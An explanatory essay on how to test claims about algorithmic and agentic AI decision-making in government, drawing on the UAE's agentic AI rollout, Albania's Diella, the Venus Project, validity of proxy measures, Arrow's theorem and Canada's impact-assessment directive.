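# Checking Claims About Machine Decision-Making in Government Before Adoption

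## Proposals to let machines govern, and what they claim

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely determine, a decision that a public official would otherwise make. These decisions range from whether one welfare application gets a second look to how a society divides its land, water and energy. Governments, agencies, software vendors, political movements and individual authors have all argued for handing decisions to machines, and "proposer" here means any of them. The idea is older than current AI. Chile's government began building Project Cybersyn, a computer system to help manage its economy, in 1971.

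Proposers usually promise that the machine will do better than the officials whose work it takes over. This promise is hard to judge from an announcement, partly because proposers use the same few words ("AI", "agent", "decision") for very different arrangements. The smallest case comes first here because it is the easiest to understand.

### One decision in a welfare office

Some welfare applications contain mistakes or false statements, but a city may have too few investigators to check every application. It can have caseworkers use their experience to choose which ones to investigate, select applications at random, or use a model to score every application and send those with the highest scores to an investigator. Amsterdam planned to use a model this way, in a system named Smart Check.

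An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that leads from an input to a result. It need not involve AI. For example, "If the declared income is above the limit, reject the application" is an algorithm that a person wrote and anyone can read. Officials applied rules like that on paper long before they had computers.

Developers build a trained model from past applications and what investigators found in them, which together are called the training data. They run a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until the scores calculated for the past applications come close to the known findings. The finished set of numbers is the model, which can then be used to score new applications. Nobody writes the scoring rule beforehand, and if the model is large, nobody may be able to work it out from the numbers afterwards.

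The model's scores therefore depend heavily on the records. Suppose investigators spent years checking mainly one neighbourhood, and the developers count every unchecked application as free of error. The records will then show errors mainly in that neighbourhood, and the model will tend to score its residents higher, even if they make no more mistakes than anyone else and the developers did not intend this.

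The city also has to settle how much power to give the score. There are roughly three degrees of delegation:

- The system advises. A caseworker sees the score, weighs it with whatever else she knows, and chooses whom to investigate.
- The system decides subject to review. Its selection stands unless a person steps in and overrules it.
- The system decides alone. Its selection takes effect before anyone has looked at it, and the applicant can at most complain afterwards.

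Systems that decide alone are hard to separate in practice from systems under human oversight, where a person reviews the output and can overrule it. A caseworker with two hundred flagged files and one afternoon may accept the system's output on all of them without checking. The system is then in effect deciding alone, whatever the procedure manual says about oversight.

A scoring model produces a single number, while an AI agent pursues a goal through several steps and takes actions itself. Systems of this kind are called "agentic AI". In the welfare office, an agent might read the application, ask the applicant for a missing payslip, compare the answer with tax records, draft the decision and send the letter. An agent offers more benefit than a score because it does the clerical work too, but it also carries more risk, because an error in the second step can affect every later step before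 a person sees any of them.

### Half of a government

The United Arab Emirates has the largest current plan of this kind. On 23 April 2026 its Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The Prime Minister said that AI models can already run a series of actions without human intervention. The government expected lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services.

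Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a Vice President who also chairs the Presidential Court, oversees the plan. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the task force that carries it out. Both men run institutions that have set themselves a higher target than the rest of the government. The Presidential Court intends to convert 75 per cent of its services, and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs 75 per cent of its operations, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*.

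Ministers' incentives also favour adoption. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes the Prime Minister as saying that the government would judge performance by speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI. Because quality counts, a minister who rushed out a bad system would not necessarily score well. But none of these criteria rewards a minister for concluding that a service should stay as it is.

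The first agents arrived on 20 May, four weeks after the announcement. The National described four of them: one helps purchasing teams find suppliers, one helps verify data in tax audits, one looks up information for staff who answer customers, and one manages IT services and assists technicians. Going by these descriptions, most of the four advise or assist an employee, and none sets a tax bill or awards a contract by itself. The Cabinet AI Advisor, which the government unveiled in September, also has an advisory role. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and draft laws, look at practice abroad and give ministers recommendations.

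On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It also reviewed the rollout plan for Mira, an assistant that people will use from March 2027 to request government services, at first mainly for work permits, passports, health care and education. Two days later the government named 17 companies as FedAI partners (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). Nine technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle, will help train federal employees (WAM, *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships*, 2026). Training by people who know the technology is useful, but it also means that officials will learn to judge AI systems partly from companies with an interest in selling them.

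According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the strategy's targets are to cut the time that government operations take by at least 50 per cent and to improve the "quality and accuracy of government outputs" by 90 per cent. WAM gives no baseline, or measure of current performance, for either figure, which makes the accuracy target hard to interpret. An office that gets 80 decisions in 100 right cannot get 90 per cent more of them right. The Cabinet may mean that that office's errors should fall from 20 to 2, or it may have some quality score in mind.

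The wording of the plan has also softened since April. In June Al Gergawi said that agentic AI "does not replace people". In August ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quoted a motto from Huda Al Hashimi, "Human leads, AI enables". By November the official target was a transition to models "supported by" agentic AI, and The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) referred to "assistive AI" throughout. Translation may explain some of the change, but the wording matters because the meaning of the 50 per cent target depends on how much is delegated to AI. A service in which an agent drafts replies for a clerk could count towards the target, as could one in which an agent issues permits alone. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy,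 chief information officer at the finance company Reem Finance, said the target is achievable if it means AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, especially simple ones in high volume. He thought differently about fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

In April the UAE government promised a phased introduction of AI agents "based on continuous performance and impact assessment", with wider rollout to follow. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs' four-stage plan puts a pilot before full-scale rollout. In May the Cabinet told every ministry and federal body to form a team under its own minister or head, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. Khaleej Times' *'UAE Government 4.0'* (2026) adds that these teams set the targets and the indicators for assessing efficiency and productivity. The bodies that adopt the agents therefore have a large say in what counts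 as success.

By late November 2026 the government does not appear to have published any of these assessments, though some may exist inside ministries or the press may have missed them. An impact assessment in the stricter sense is written before adoption and examines whom a system could harm and how to limit that harm. Even a published assessment might not meet that definition, because a "continuous" assessment covers a system already in use and tends to measure other things.

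### A minister made of software

Albania's government went further in name in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a piece of software with a woman's face and voice, as the cabinet member responsible for public procurement. He said it would rid public tenders of corruption entirely. Diella had been in use since the start of that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain documents.

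Helping someone obtain a certificate is very different from choosing who gets a road contract. At the launch, the government gave few details about how the system would judge bids or which humans would check it. The decree that appointed the new cabinet also gave Rama legal responsibility for setting up and running the virtual minister. The launch established only a title and an intention. To show that Diella decides tenders, the government would have to say which ones, at what stage of the procedure, and who signed the award.

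### A whole society

Jacque Fresco, an American industrial designer and futurist, wanted machines to govern everything. He had taken part in the Technocracy Movement of the 1930s, which wanted scientific experts to run the economy. With Roxanne Meadows he founded the Venus Project, a Florida organisation that promotes what he called a resource-based economy. In such an economy, all the Earth's resources would be the common heritage of its inhabitants, and everyone would receive goods and services without money, credit or barter.

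A successor group hosts a copy of The Venus Project's FAQ from before 2018. The organisation answers question 65, on who makes the decisions in a resource-based economy, with "No one does." It says decisions would follow from new technology and the Earth's carrying capacity (how much life its resources can support), with computers and sensors supplying the information.

In *Designing the Future*, Fresco (2007) expected sensors in farming regions to measure the water table, soil nutrients, insects and plant diseases, and computers to manage the farms accordingly. Similar feedback would spread to the rest of the economy, where an automated inventory would match factory output to people's orders. Fresco compared this to a nervous system, in which the body responds to an infected toe without a committee of cells meeting to inform the brain. Machines would provide "information rather than opinion",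 and people would play a shrinking role in decisions. According to the organisation's answers, people may play no significant role in decisions by the later part of this century.

The Venus Project would have computers manage resources but not monitor people, and it calls such monitoring socially offensive. Engineers and programmers would plan the transition but not dictate policy. Before wider adoption, the organisation wants to build an experimental city to test whether the designs work. When it wrote its answers, that city existed only as blueprints and a fundraising effort.

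The claim that "no one decides" depends on Fresco's forecast that shortages will end. A sensor can measure how fast a water table is falling, but if a town and a farm both want the remaining water, the measurement does not settle which of them goes short. Fresco saw that the machinery needs a purpose, and asked what end people wish their culture to serve. His answer was the well-being of all people and the protection of the environment, and he thought the rest would then be easy to work out. But the town and the farm can both accept that purpose and still disagree about the water. Fresco's solution is abundance, with enough of everything that nobody has to go short. Even then, somebody would have to choose where the sensors go and what the programs aim for.

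Robin Cox, a socialist who likes the idea of free access to goods, makes a similar objection in *Against Technocracy (Part 2)*. He argues that decisions affecting many people involve their values and interests, so those people should have a say, and no machine, however sophisticated, can take that over from them. Cox also reads Fresco as favouring decentralised decisions, but in the Venus Project's own answers Fresco writes that computers now make it possible to return to centralisation "with some advantage".

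### What the proposers claim

For all their difference in size, these proposals rest on much the same claims.

The plainest claim is that the machine is accurate, meaning that the flagged applications really do contain errors or the crops get the water they need. Proposers often confuse this with a separate claim, that the machine is better than officials. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time is more accurate than caseworkers who are right 60 per cent of the time, but less accurate than caseworkers who are right 80 per cent of the time. The Venus Project bases its case for superiority largely on the fact that computers can process trillions of bits a second, which no human can. That speed does not show that computers choose well.

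Another claim is that machines will decide fairly. The Venus Project expects "equitable" decisions that favour no nation or group. In the welfare office, the claim would be narrower, for instance that false positives (people the system wrongly flags) do not fall mainly on one part of the population. Manish Ranjan of the market research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that bias is a particular concern in a population as multilingual as the UAE's, and that governments need to test their models before deployment and keep auditing them afterwards.

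Nearly every proponent promises savings. The UAE government expects lower operating costs. The Venus Project says its circular cities would be cheap to build because engineers need to design only one eighth of the circle and can then repeat it. A fair estimate of an automated service's cost would have to include training, human reviewers and correcting wrong decisions.

Proposers also claim that people will stay in control, for example with the phrase "Human leads, AI enables." The Venus Project says that machines will not take over, but that people will eventually assign them the tasks. Checking a claim of control requires knowing who can overrule the system, how much time and information that person has, and whether they ever overrule it. Aben Pagar, a digital risk consultant at Konexo, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*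 that many governance frameworks in the Gulf are well articulated as strategy but still maturing in day-to-day operations.

The last claim is freedom from politics, which is probably what draws people to the grander proposals. Rama offered tenders without corruption, and Fresco offered a world without politicians. This claim is hard to reconcile with the promise of human control. If ministers can overrule the machine, anyone who influences them can still influence the result. If nobody can overrule it, the people who choose its goals and data make the political decisions, and the public may find it harder to identify them.

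## Separating what can be tested from what must be chosen

The claim that "AI will make government services faster and better" is too vague for any evidence to contradict. If waiting times fall but mistakes rise, a minister can point to the waiting times, and even if waits and mistakes both increase, she can say the system needs another year. The claim becomes testable once its proposer says, before the test, which results would show it is wrong.

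To do that, the proposer has to specify in advance the decision, the people it affects, the outcome to measure, the baseline for comparison, the size of the improvement, and the result that would count as failure. The table does this for two claims, one typical of the UAE's plan and the other typical of the Venus Project's resource-based economy. The figures are hypothetical.

| | "AI makes the service faster and better" | "Computers arrive at the right allocation" |
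|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to renew a work permit | How much reservoir water to release each day to a town and to nearby farms |
| People affected | Everyone who applies at one ministry from March to August | The town's residents and the farm households, for one dry season |
| Outcome | Days from application to decision; share of decisions that senior officers find wrong when they recheck a random sample without knowing who decided | Total water used; litres per resident per day; size of the harvest |
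| Baseline | Clerks, who handle a random half of the applications in the same months | The engineers' present schedule, which a similar valley keeps using that season |
| Improvement | Median time falls from 10 days to 5, and wrong decisions from 6 in 100 to 4 | 10 per cent less water |
| Failure | A median above 5 days, or more than 4 wrong decisions in 100 | A smaller saving, any day with under 100 litres per resident, or a harvest below 90 per cent of normal |

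The clerks work in the same months as the AI because waiting times will fall anyway if the ministry hires staff or shortens its form during the test. The outcome has to be chosen before the test because measures can also improve by luck. Suppose a ministry tracks ten unrelated measures and its AI system affects none of them. If each has a one in twenty chance of looking better by luck, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will, and a proposer who chooses the outcome afterwards can report that one.

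The smaller the improvement, the more cases the test needs. With 500 permits on each side, the table's error rates mean about 30 wrong decisions by clerks and 20 by the AI. Even if the two were equally accurate, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance more than one time in ten. The ministry would need closer to 2,000 permits on each side.

The baseline should include a simple method as well as the officials who now make the decision. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Dressel and Farid in which a formula using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. People with little or no experience of criminal justice matched COMPAS. A court that compared COMPAS only with random guessing would have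 missed these results.

Rewriting changed the water claim more than the permit claim. The table replaces the Venus Project's words "equitable and sustainable" with two limits, 100 litres and 90 per cent of a harvest. A trial can show whether a program keeps to those limits, but not whether 100 litres is a better limit than 120.

### Whether the record measures the right thing

A proposer can settle all six points and still measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state, West Dakota, that drops its minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes both a driving test and a computer's risk evaluation. The state expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10 per cent more licensed teenagers, which is close to a testable claim. But accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations instead, and the gain in safety is much smaller than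 the state expected. The policy also has effects outside the claim, which a count of accidents would not measure. For example, the model treats a wealthy neighbourhood as a sign of low risk, so some families move to one, and house prices there rise.

The speeding problem is a problem of validity. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, call a measure, test or model valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer means to measure. In one of their main examples, courts want to know who will commit another crime, but developers usually train models on who gets arrested again, because nobody has a record of every crime.

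Suppose that in each of two districts, 200 of every 1,000 people released commit another offence. Police arrest half of these offenders in the district they patrol heavily, and a quarter in the other. For every 1,000 people released, the records will show 100 rearrests in the heavily patrolled district and 50 in the other. A model that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate people in the heavily patrolled district as twice as risky, and a test against the same records would confirm its accuracy.

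Health care has a similar case. In the online summary of their paper, Wang and colleagues list what each of eight systems is meant to predict and what it actually predicts. ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, predicts healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. But people who have trouble getting treatment cost less than equally ill people who get it easily.

To find such gaps, Coston and colleagues suggest asking proposers what they would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future, then comparing that question with the outcomes in their data. At a child welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, the question might be whether the child will suffer harm in the next year. The agency may have recorded only whether someone reported the family again within six months, or whether it took the child away within two years.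 People sometimes report families where there has been no harm, and much harm goes unreported. They are also more likely to report poor families and families of colour again, whatever the risk. And the agency can only remove a child from a family it has investigated, so removal records provide little information about the other families.

A stand-in can still be good enough, and a proposer can produce evidence that it is. A Pennsylvania county's hotline uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score the risk that a child will end up in foster care. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later. This is better evidence than more foster care records would be, because hospital data don't depend on caseworkers' decisions in the same way. It is weaker evidence about neglect, which often causes no injury.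 Coston and colleagues also pass on a warning that a second measure may share the faults of the first.

Past decisions also affect the records. Wang and colleagues describe a model that learned from hospital data that patients with asthma were less likely than others to be readmitted soon. These patients did well because doctors tended to send them to intensive care. If a hospital gave asthma patients less care because of their low risk scores, it would be taking away the treatment that led to those scores.

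Coston and colleagues want proposers to write down their answers to questions like these, along with the benefit they expect, and use them to decide whether a model is appropriate at all. Their list is a sketch, not yet a tested procedure. They also say that good answers about validity would not be enough to justify a system.

### Predictions and decisions

Even a valid and accurate prediction may be of little use to officials. This is the most basic objection Wang and colleagues raise against predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term excludes programs that apply written eligibility rules or imitate officials' past decisions. A welfare model like Amsterdam's is a borderline case because it looks for mistakes already in the application.

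A college might correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because she is failing and one because he is moving to another city. Tutoring could help her but not him. Decisions can also change the predicted outcome. A judge who sets a high bail because of a high risk score may make the defendant more likely to reoffend.

In defense of prediction, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compare some policy decisions to taking an umbrella, where a forecast is all you need because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across any policy problem of this kind, which seems slightly too strong. Choosing which welfare applications to check comes close, because checking an application doesn't change whether it already contains a mistake. But the city might prevent more mistakes by writing a clearer form, and it can't use a risk score to compare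 the two options. More than thirty researchers, including several from the groups behind both papers, have since returned to the problem in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025).

Wang and colleagues make six further objections. One is the validity problem, and another is that no adjustment to a model can satisfy every measure of fairness at once. The others are these:

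- The population changes. The Public Safety Assessment, another American tool for decisions before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts there detain too many people.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict. Epic, a large healthcare software company, claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning tool, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A study in 2021 measured 0.63, after hospitals had begun using it.
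- Appeals cost time. People who want to challenge a decision need an explanation and someone to review the case, which uses up some of the staff time that the developer promised to save.
- People respond to the rule. A proposed formula for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant. A patient whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting one, which weakened the incentive to look after them. This was one reason why the proposal failed.

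To see how widely the objections apply, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization, and studied eight with serious consequences. Developers had commonly claimed that these systems were accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues found at least some evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases, but the strength of that evidence varies a lot. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, all seven findings are partial or circumstantial, perhaps partly because developers disclose so little.

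Several of the objections also apply to people. A judge can't see unreported crimes either, and has no special ability to predict what a defendant will do. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative were worse. Their objections are therefore most useful as a list of things to test against the baseline.

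In their 2023 draft, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the journal version (2024), they wrote instead that it fails on its own terms. The later claim is easier to check because it concerns what developers promised. Whether a government should use a system that does what its developers promised also depends on what the system is for.

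### Who chooses the goal

A program that chooses between options needs a formula for scoring them, called an objective function. Suppose a welfare office can set its model to flag 100 applications, of which 60 contain errors, or 200 applications, of which 80 do. The longer list catches 20 more errors but sends investigators to 80 more people whose applications were fine. The office should use the longer list if it thinks a missed error is five times as bad as a needless investigation, and the shorter one if it thinks a missed error is three times as bad. Testing can measure how many errors and needless investigations each setting produces, but someone has to decide how much worse a missed error is.

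The Venus Project makes such choices too. It says that its own aims are the "basic design parameters" for its cities, and that it would choose between methods by how much energy they require. Using the least energy is one goal among many, and it could favour a method that saves electricity over one that saves land or labour. The project's FAQ includes the question of who decides what counts as a high standard of living. The organisation answers with a list that includes medical care, education, housing and leisure, but does not say who decides.

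A machine could perhaps take its goal from the public instead. Everyone would rank the options, and the computer would work out what society as a whole prefers. Suppose a district has enough spare water for only one use, and three voters rank the possibilities from best to worst:

- Ana: town, farms, wetland
- Ben: farms, wetland, town
- Chloe: wetland, town, farms

Ana and Chloe prefer the town to the farms, Ana and Ben prefer the farms to the wetland, and Ben and Chloe prefer the wetland to the town. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whatever the computer picks, two of the three voters would prefer another option.

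If the computer holds two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the remaining option always wins. Whoever programs the order of the votes therefore decides where the water goes. For example, if the first vote is between the town and the farms, the town wins and then loses to the wetland.

Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, showed in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options, by two or more people, into one ranking for society. In its usual modern form it has four conditions:

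- Universal scope: whatever rankings people hold, the rule produces a complete and consistent ranking. Consistent means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, society's ranking puts A above B.
- Independence: society's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone places C.
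- No dictator: there is no one person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule for a finite number of people can meet all four. Majority voting breaks the universal scope condition, as the three voters show. Awarding points breaks independence. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, the town, the farms and the wetland each get three. If Chloe then moves the town above the wetland, the town has four points and the farms still have three. The town is now ahead of the farms, even though nobody has changed how they rank those two.

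Arrow's theorem holds whether a clerk or a computer applies the rule, however powerful the computer, so no proposer can deliver a machine that meets all four conditions. The theorem also applies to parliaments' voting rules, so it does not prove that machines govern worse than parliaments. Nor does it show that circles are common. Majority voting with an odd number of voters produces no circles if the voters can all place the options on one scale, such as a tax rate from low to high, and each prefers options closer to a personal favourite.

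The theorem also doesn't apply if a machine uses more information than rankings, such as how strongly each person feels, but then somebody has to decide how to compare Ana's strength of feeling with Ben's. Or the machine could ignore what people want and rank the options by a survey of resources, which is roughly what the Venus Project proposes. This gives up unanimity, because the survey might put A above B when everyone prefers B.

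### The economic calculation debate

Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone can calculate the best use of a whole economy's resources. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920 by arguing that planners in a socialist economy could not. Dahdah (1987), in *History and Analysis of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, explains Mises's reasoning that without a market for capital goods such as machinery, planners have no rational way to price them or divide them among their possible uses.

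For example, one bridge design might need 500 tonnes of steel and 20,000 hours of work, and another 300 tonnes and 30,000 hours. If steel costs $1,000 a tonne and labour $30 an hour, the first design is cheaper, at $1.1 million against $1.2 million. If steel costs $2,000 a tonne, the second is cheaper, at $1.5 million against $1.6 million. The planner can't tell which bridge to build from the tonnes and hours without knowing the prices.

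Mises did not think every decision needed prices. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, quote his example of an isolated farmer, who can judge for himself whether to expand his pasture or do more hunting. Mises was concerned with economies too complicated for one mind to survey. Robin Cox, in *Against Technocracy (Part 2)*, approves of the Venus Project's plan to keep accounts in purely physical quantities, because he thinks people need a common unit only when they exchange things. The bridges are a difficulty for this view, because the builder has to weigh steel against labour even though nobody is exchanging anything.

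Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that the same equations describe an ideal socialist economy and a perfectly competitive market. In 1935 the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that solving thousands of them would be difficult in practice. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything in surplus. In the 1960s, Lange thought a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He still saw a use for markets, partly because some economies might be too complex for any computer.

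Cottrell and Cockshott proposed to measure costs in hours of labour and to let consumers' choices guide part of the plan. They claimed that computers available in 1993 could handle the calculation. Evidence can settle this part of the debate, because anyone can build a model economy with a given number of products, run the program and time it. Computers have become much faster since then, so a critic who relies only on the number of equations has a weak case.

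Don Lavoie, a later defender of Mises and Hayek, argued instead that planners could not set up the equations in the first place, because technologies and preferences keep changing and competing firms have to discover them. In *Against Hayek*, Cottrell and Cockshott (2007) address the argument about information by comparing prices to a telecommunications system and considering how much information is lost in it. The Venus Project's sensors could supply some of the numbers, such as soil moisture, but they would be less help with how a family weighs a bigger flat against a shorter commute, or with a process that nobody has invented yet. A trial could also test part of this by comparing a planner's forecast of demand with what people later ask for.

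Faster computers and better data won't settle whose wishes the calculation should serve. Mises wanted to get the most useful effect out of given resources, and Cottrell and Cockshott respond, "Useful effect for whom, as defined by whom?" The question is awkward for defenders of markets as well as for planners. A market gives more weight to people with more money, so a household that wants to fill a swimming pool can outbid a poor farmer for the same water. A planner's program gives people whatever weight its objective function implies. Lange's example of an objective was to increase national income as much as possible over a certain period. A program that looks thirty years ahead will probably invest more and leave less to consume now than one that looks five years ahead, and a retired person might reasonably prefer the five-year program.

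### When a dispute really is technical

The advocates' best reply is that people disagree about goals less than they think. In *Jacque Fresco*, the text accompanying a video on decisions, The Venus Project calls "Who makes the decisions?" the old question and says the real one is how people arrive at decisions. It also blames much of today's confusion on vague language and thinks that anyone who can state a problem precisely is more than halfway to solving it.

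A lot of government work fits this description. Once a city has agreed to minimise its average ambulance response time with twelve ambulances, where to park them is a mathematical problem, and a program will probably solve it better than a committee. Using a program also has an advantage over ordinary lawmaking, because a programmer has to write some goal down, and others can object to it if the city publishes it. Wang and colleagues cite Johnson and Zhang, who argue that officials writing eligibility rules rarely make their goals precise or test whether the rules achieve them, and that organised groups can get the rules to favour them.

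People who agree on a goal in words may disagree once it is stated in numbers. Achieving the fastest average response might mean putting most ambulances near the city centre, where most calls come from, and leaving outlying villages with a long wait. A rule that an ambulance must reach everyone within 15 minutes would require spreading them out. Supporters of either arrangement could say they want fast ambulances.

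A proposer can find out how much of a dispute is technical by asking each side, before the trial, what result would change its mind. If the town and the farms would both accept whichever schedule uses less water within the agreed limits, a trial can settle the dispute. If the farmers believe the forecast and still object to the town's 100 litres, someone with the authority to set that limit has to do so before the program runs.

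## Who has the duty to check

A proposer can make a testable claim and then never test it, because tests cost money and a bad result embarrasses whoever paid for the test. A government therefore has to decide in advance who will check the claim. The work divides into five roles.

| Role | Who should hold it | Who holds it in Canada's federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim | The proposer | The department that wants the system, sometimes repeating a vendor |
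| Proves it | The proposer, with test results from the vendor | The senior official in charge of the programme |
| Verifies it | Someone who neither built, sells nor wants the system | Experts whom the department picks, or nobody if the system scores as low-risk |
| Authorises adoption | An official or elected body that answers to the public for the result | For high-risk systems, the head of the department or a committee of ministers |
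| Can stop it | Someone who sees the results and loses nothing by stopping it | The department, that committee, and in some cases a court |

Proving a claim and verifying it are different jobs. A department proves its claim by producing evidence, such as a count of wrong decisions by the model and by its clerks. The verifier looks for mistakes in that evidence, such as the clerks having been given harder cases. Most people are bad at proofreading their own writing, and a department that checks its own evidence has the same trouble, along with a motive to overlook mistakes.

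In the UAE, ministries set their own targets for AI agents, so the same people can end up making claims about a system, supplying the evidence and verifying it. The official who authorised a system can usually withdraw it too, but she would have to admit that she was wrong to approve it. It therefore helps if a second body can also withdraw the system.

### The burden of proof

Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses the argument if it is missing. Suppose a welfare office's model flags single mothers too often. To show this, a critic would need to know the family status of everyone the model scored and what the investigators found. The office holds those records, and privacy law probably keeps them from the critic. If the critic has to prove harm, the office can win by doing nothing, and keeping worse records makes its position even safer. Requiring the office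 to prove that its model is fair gives it a reason to keep good records.

The proposer also gets most of the benefit if the system works, while most of the errors if it doesn't fall on applicants, who can't take their application to another welfare office. Other fields where strangers bear the risk already put the burden of proving safety on the operator. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission by an advocacy group, asks the Canadian government to require a safety case for advanced AI, like those used in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

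The main argument against this rule is that clerks make mistakes too, and nobody asks them to prove anything. If clerks get 6 work permits in 100 wrong and an AI system would get 4 wrong, a ministry that handles 50,000 permits a year makes 1,000 avoidable mistakes each year it waits for proof. Gathering evidence is also expensive. A large vendor can spread the cost over many customers, but a small town with a useful idea may give up. Some evidence comes only from using a system, so a government that demanded all of it beforehand could never adopt one.

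These objections are strong against a demand for certainty but weaker against the rule itself, because the proposer can bear the burden without having to prove much. A city might accept a test on old records for software that sorts its mail, but ask for a controlled trial before letting software stop anyone's benefits. The calculation about the permits also assumes that the AI system is better, which nobody knows yet. If it gets 8 in 100 wrong, adopting it early adds 1,000 mistakes a year.

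A proposer can't show an improvement on the baseline if the ministry has never measured its own error rate, and a ministry that dislikes the proposal could exploit this. It seems fair to make the ministry measure that rate and leave the rest of the burden with the proposer.

### Plans that no public body has to examine

Anyone may publish a plan to run society by computer, as Jacque Fresco did with the Venus Project, and no official has to examine it. This is surely better than having officials vet political ideas, but the burden of proof stays with whoever proposes the plan. A reader who doubts that computers would allocate water correctly does not have to prove the Venus Project wrong. If the movement offers no evidence, the reader can reasonably decline to believe the claim.

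Nobody can compel a movement to produce evidence, and nobody has the job of verifying what it does produce. Verification depends on whoever takes an interest, whether that is a critic like Robin Cox, a graduate student with a simulation or a journalist. An author can make verification easier by publishing the assumptions and the program, and by stating what result would count as failure.

A public duty to check arises when the movement asks for something that only the public can give, such as land for an experimental city, a grant, or votes. Whoever takes up the request becomes responsible for supporting the claim behind it. A minister who wanted Fresco's sensors and computers to manage a real river would become the proposer, and would need better evidence than a book from 2007. Volunteers who move to an experimental city can accept some of the risk for themselves, but not for their children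 or for farmers downstream.

### The idea of an impact assessment

For plans that do reach a government, the usual first check is an impact assessment, an idea that comes from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, an American federal agency that plans a major project, such as a dam, has to publish a statement of the project's likely environmental effects and the alternatives. The public can comment on a draft before the agency decides, and opponents can sue over a careless statement. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act doesn't stop an agency from going ahead with a harmful project if it has properly examined the harm.

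In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, proposed something similar for software. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Dillon Reisman and three colleagues recommended that each public agency publish a list of its automated decision systems and assess how each could affect fairness and rights, and that it do so before acquiring a new one. Outside researchers would get access to test the systems. The public would comment, and people could challenge assessments they thought inadequate.

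In this design, the agency writes the first version and outsiders then look for faults in it. Governments that have adopted the idea have mostly kept the agency's role and reduced the outsiders' role.

### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, introduced its version in 2019. The directive covers systems that make or support a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a visa or a benefit. It does not cover systems that are still in a test environment. Going by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the guidance that accompanies it, a department goes through these steps:

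1. It consults its lawyers at the concept stage, before it builds or buys anything.
2. At the start of design it answers the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that puts the project at one of four impact levels.
3. It tests the data and the model for bias and sets up whatever else that level requires, such as staff training.
4. From Level II upwards it has experts review the system.
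5. Shortly before launch it answers the questionnaire again, this time for the system it actually built, and publishes the result.
6. It publishes the experts' review or a plain summary of it, and gets approval to launch if the level calls for approval.
7. After launch it monitors the results, and it updates the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system changes.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The risk score as a percentage of the maximum determines the level.

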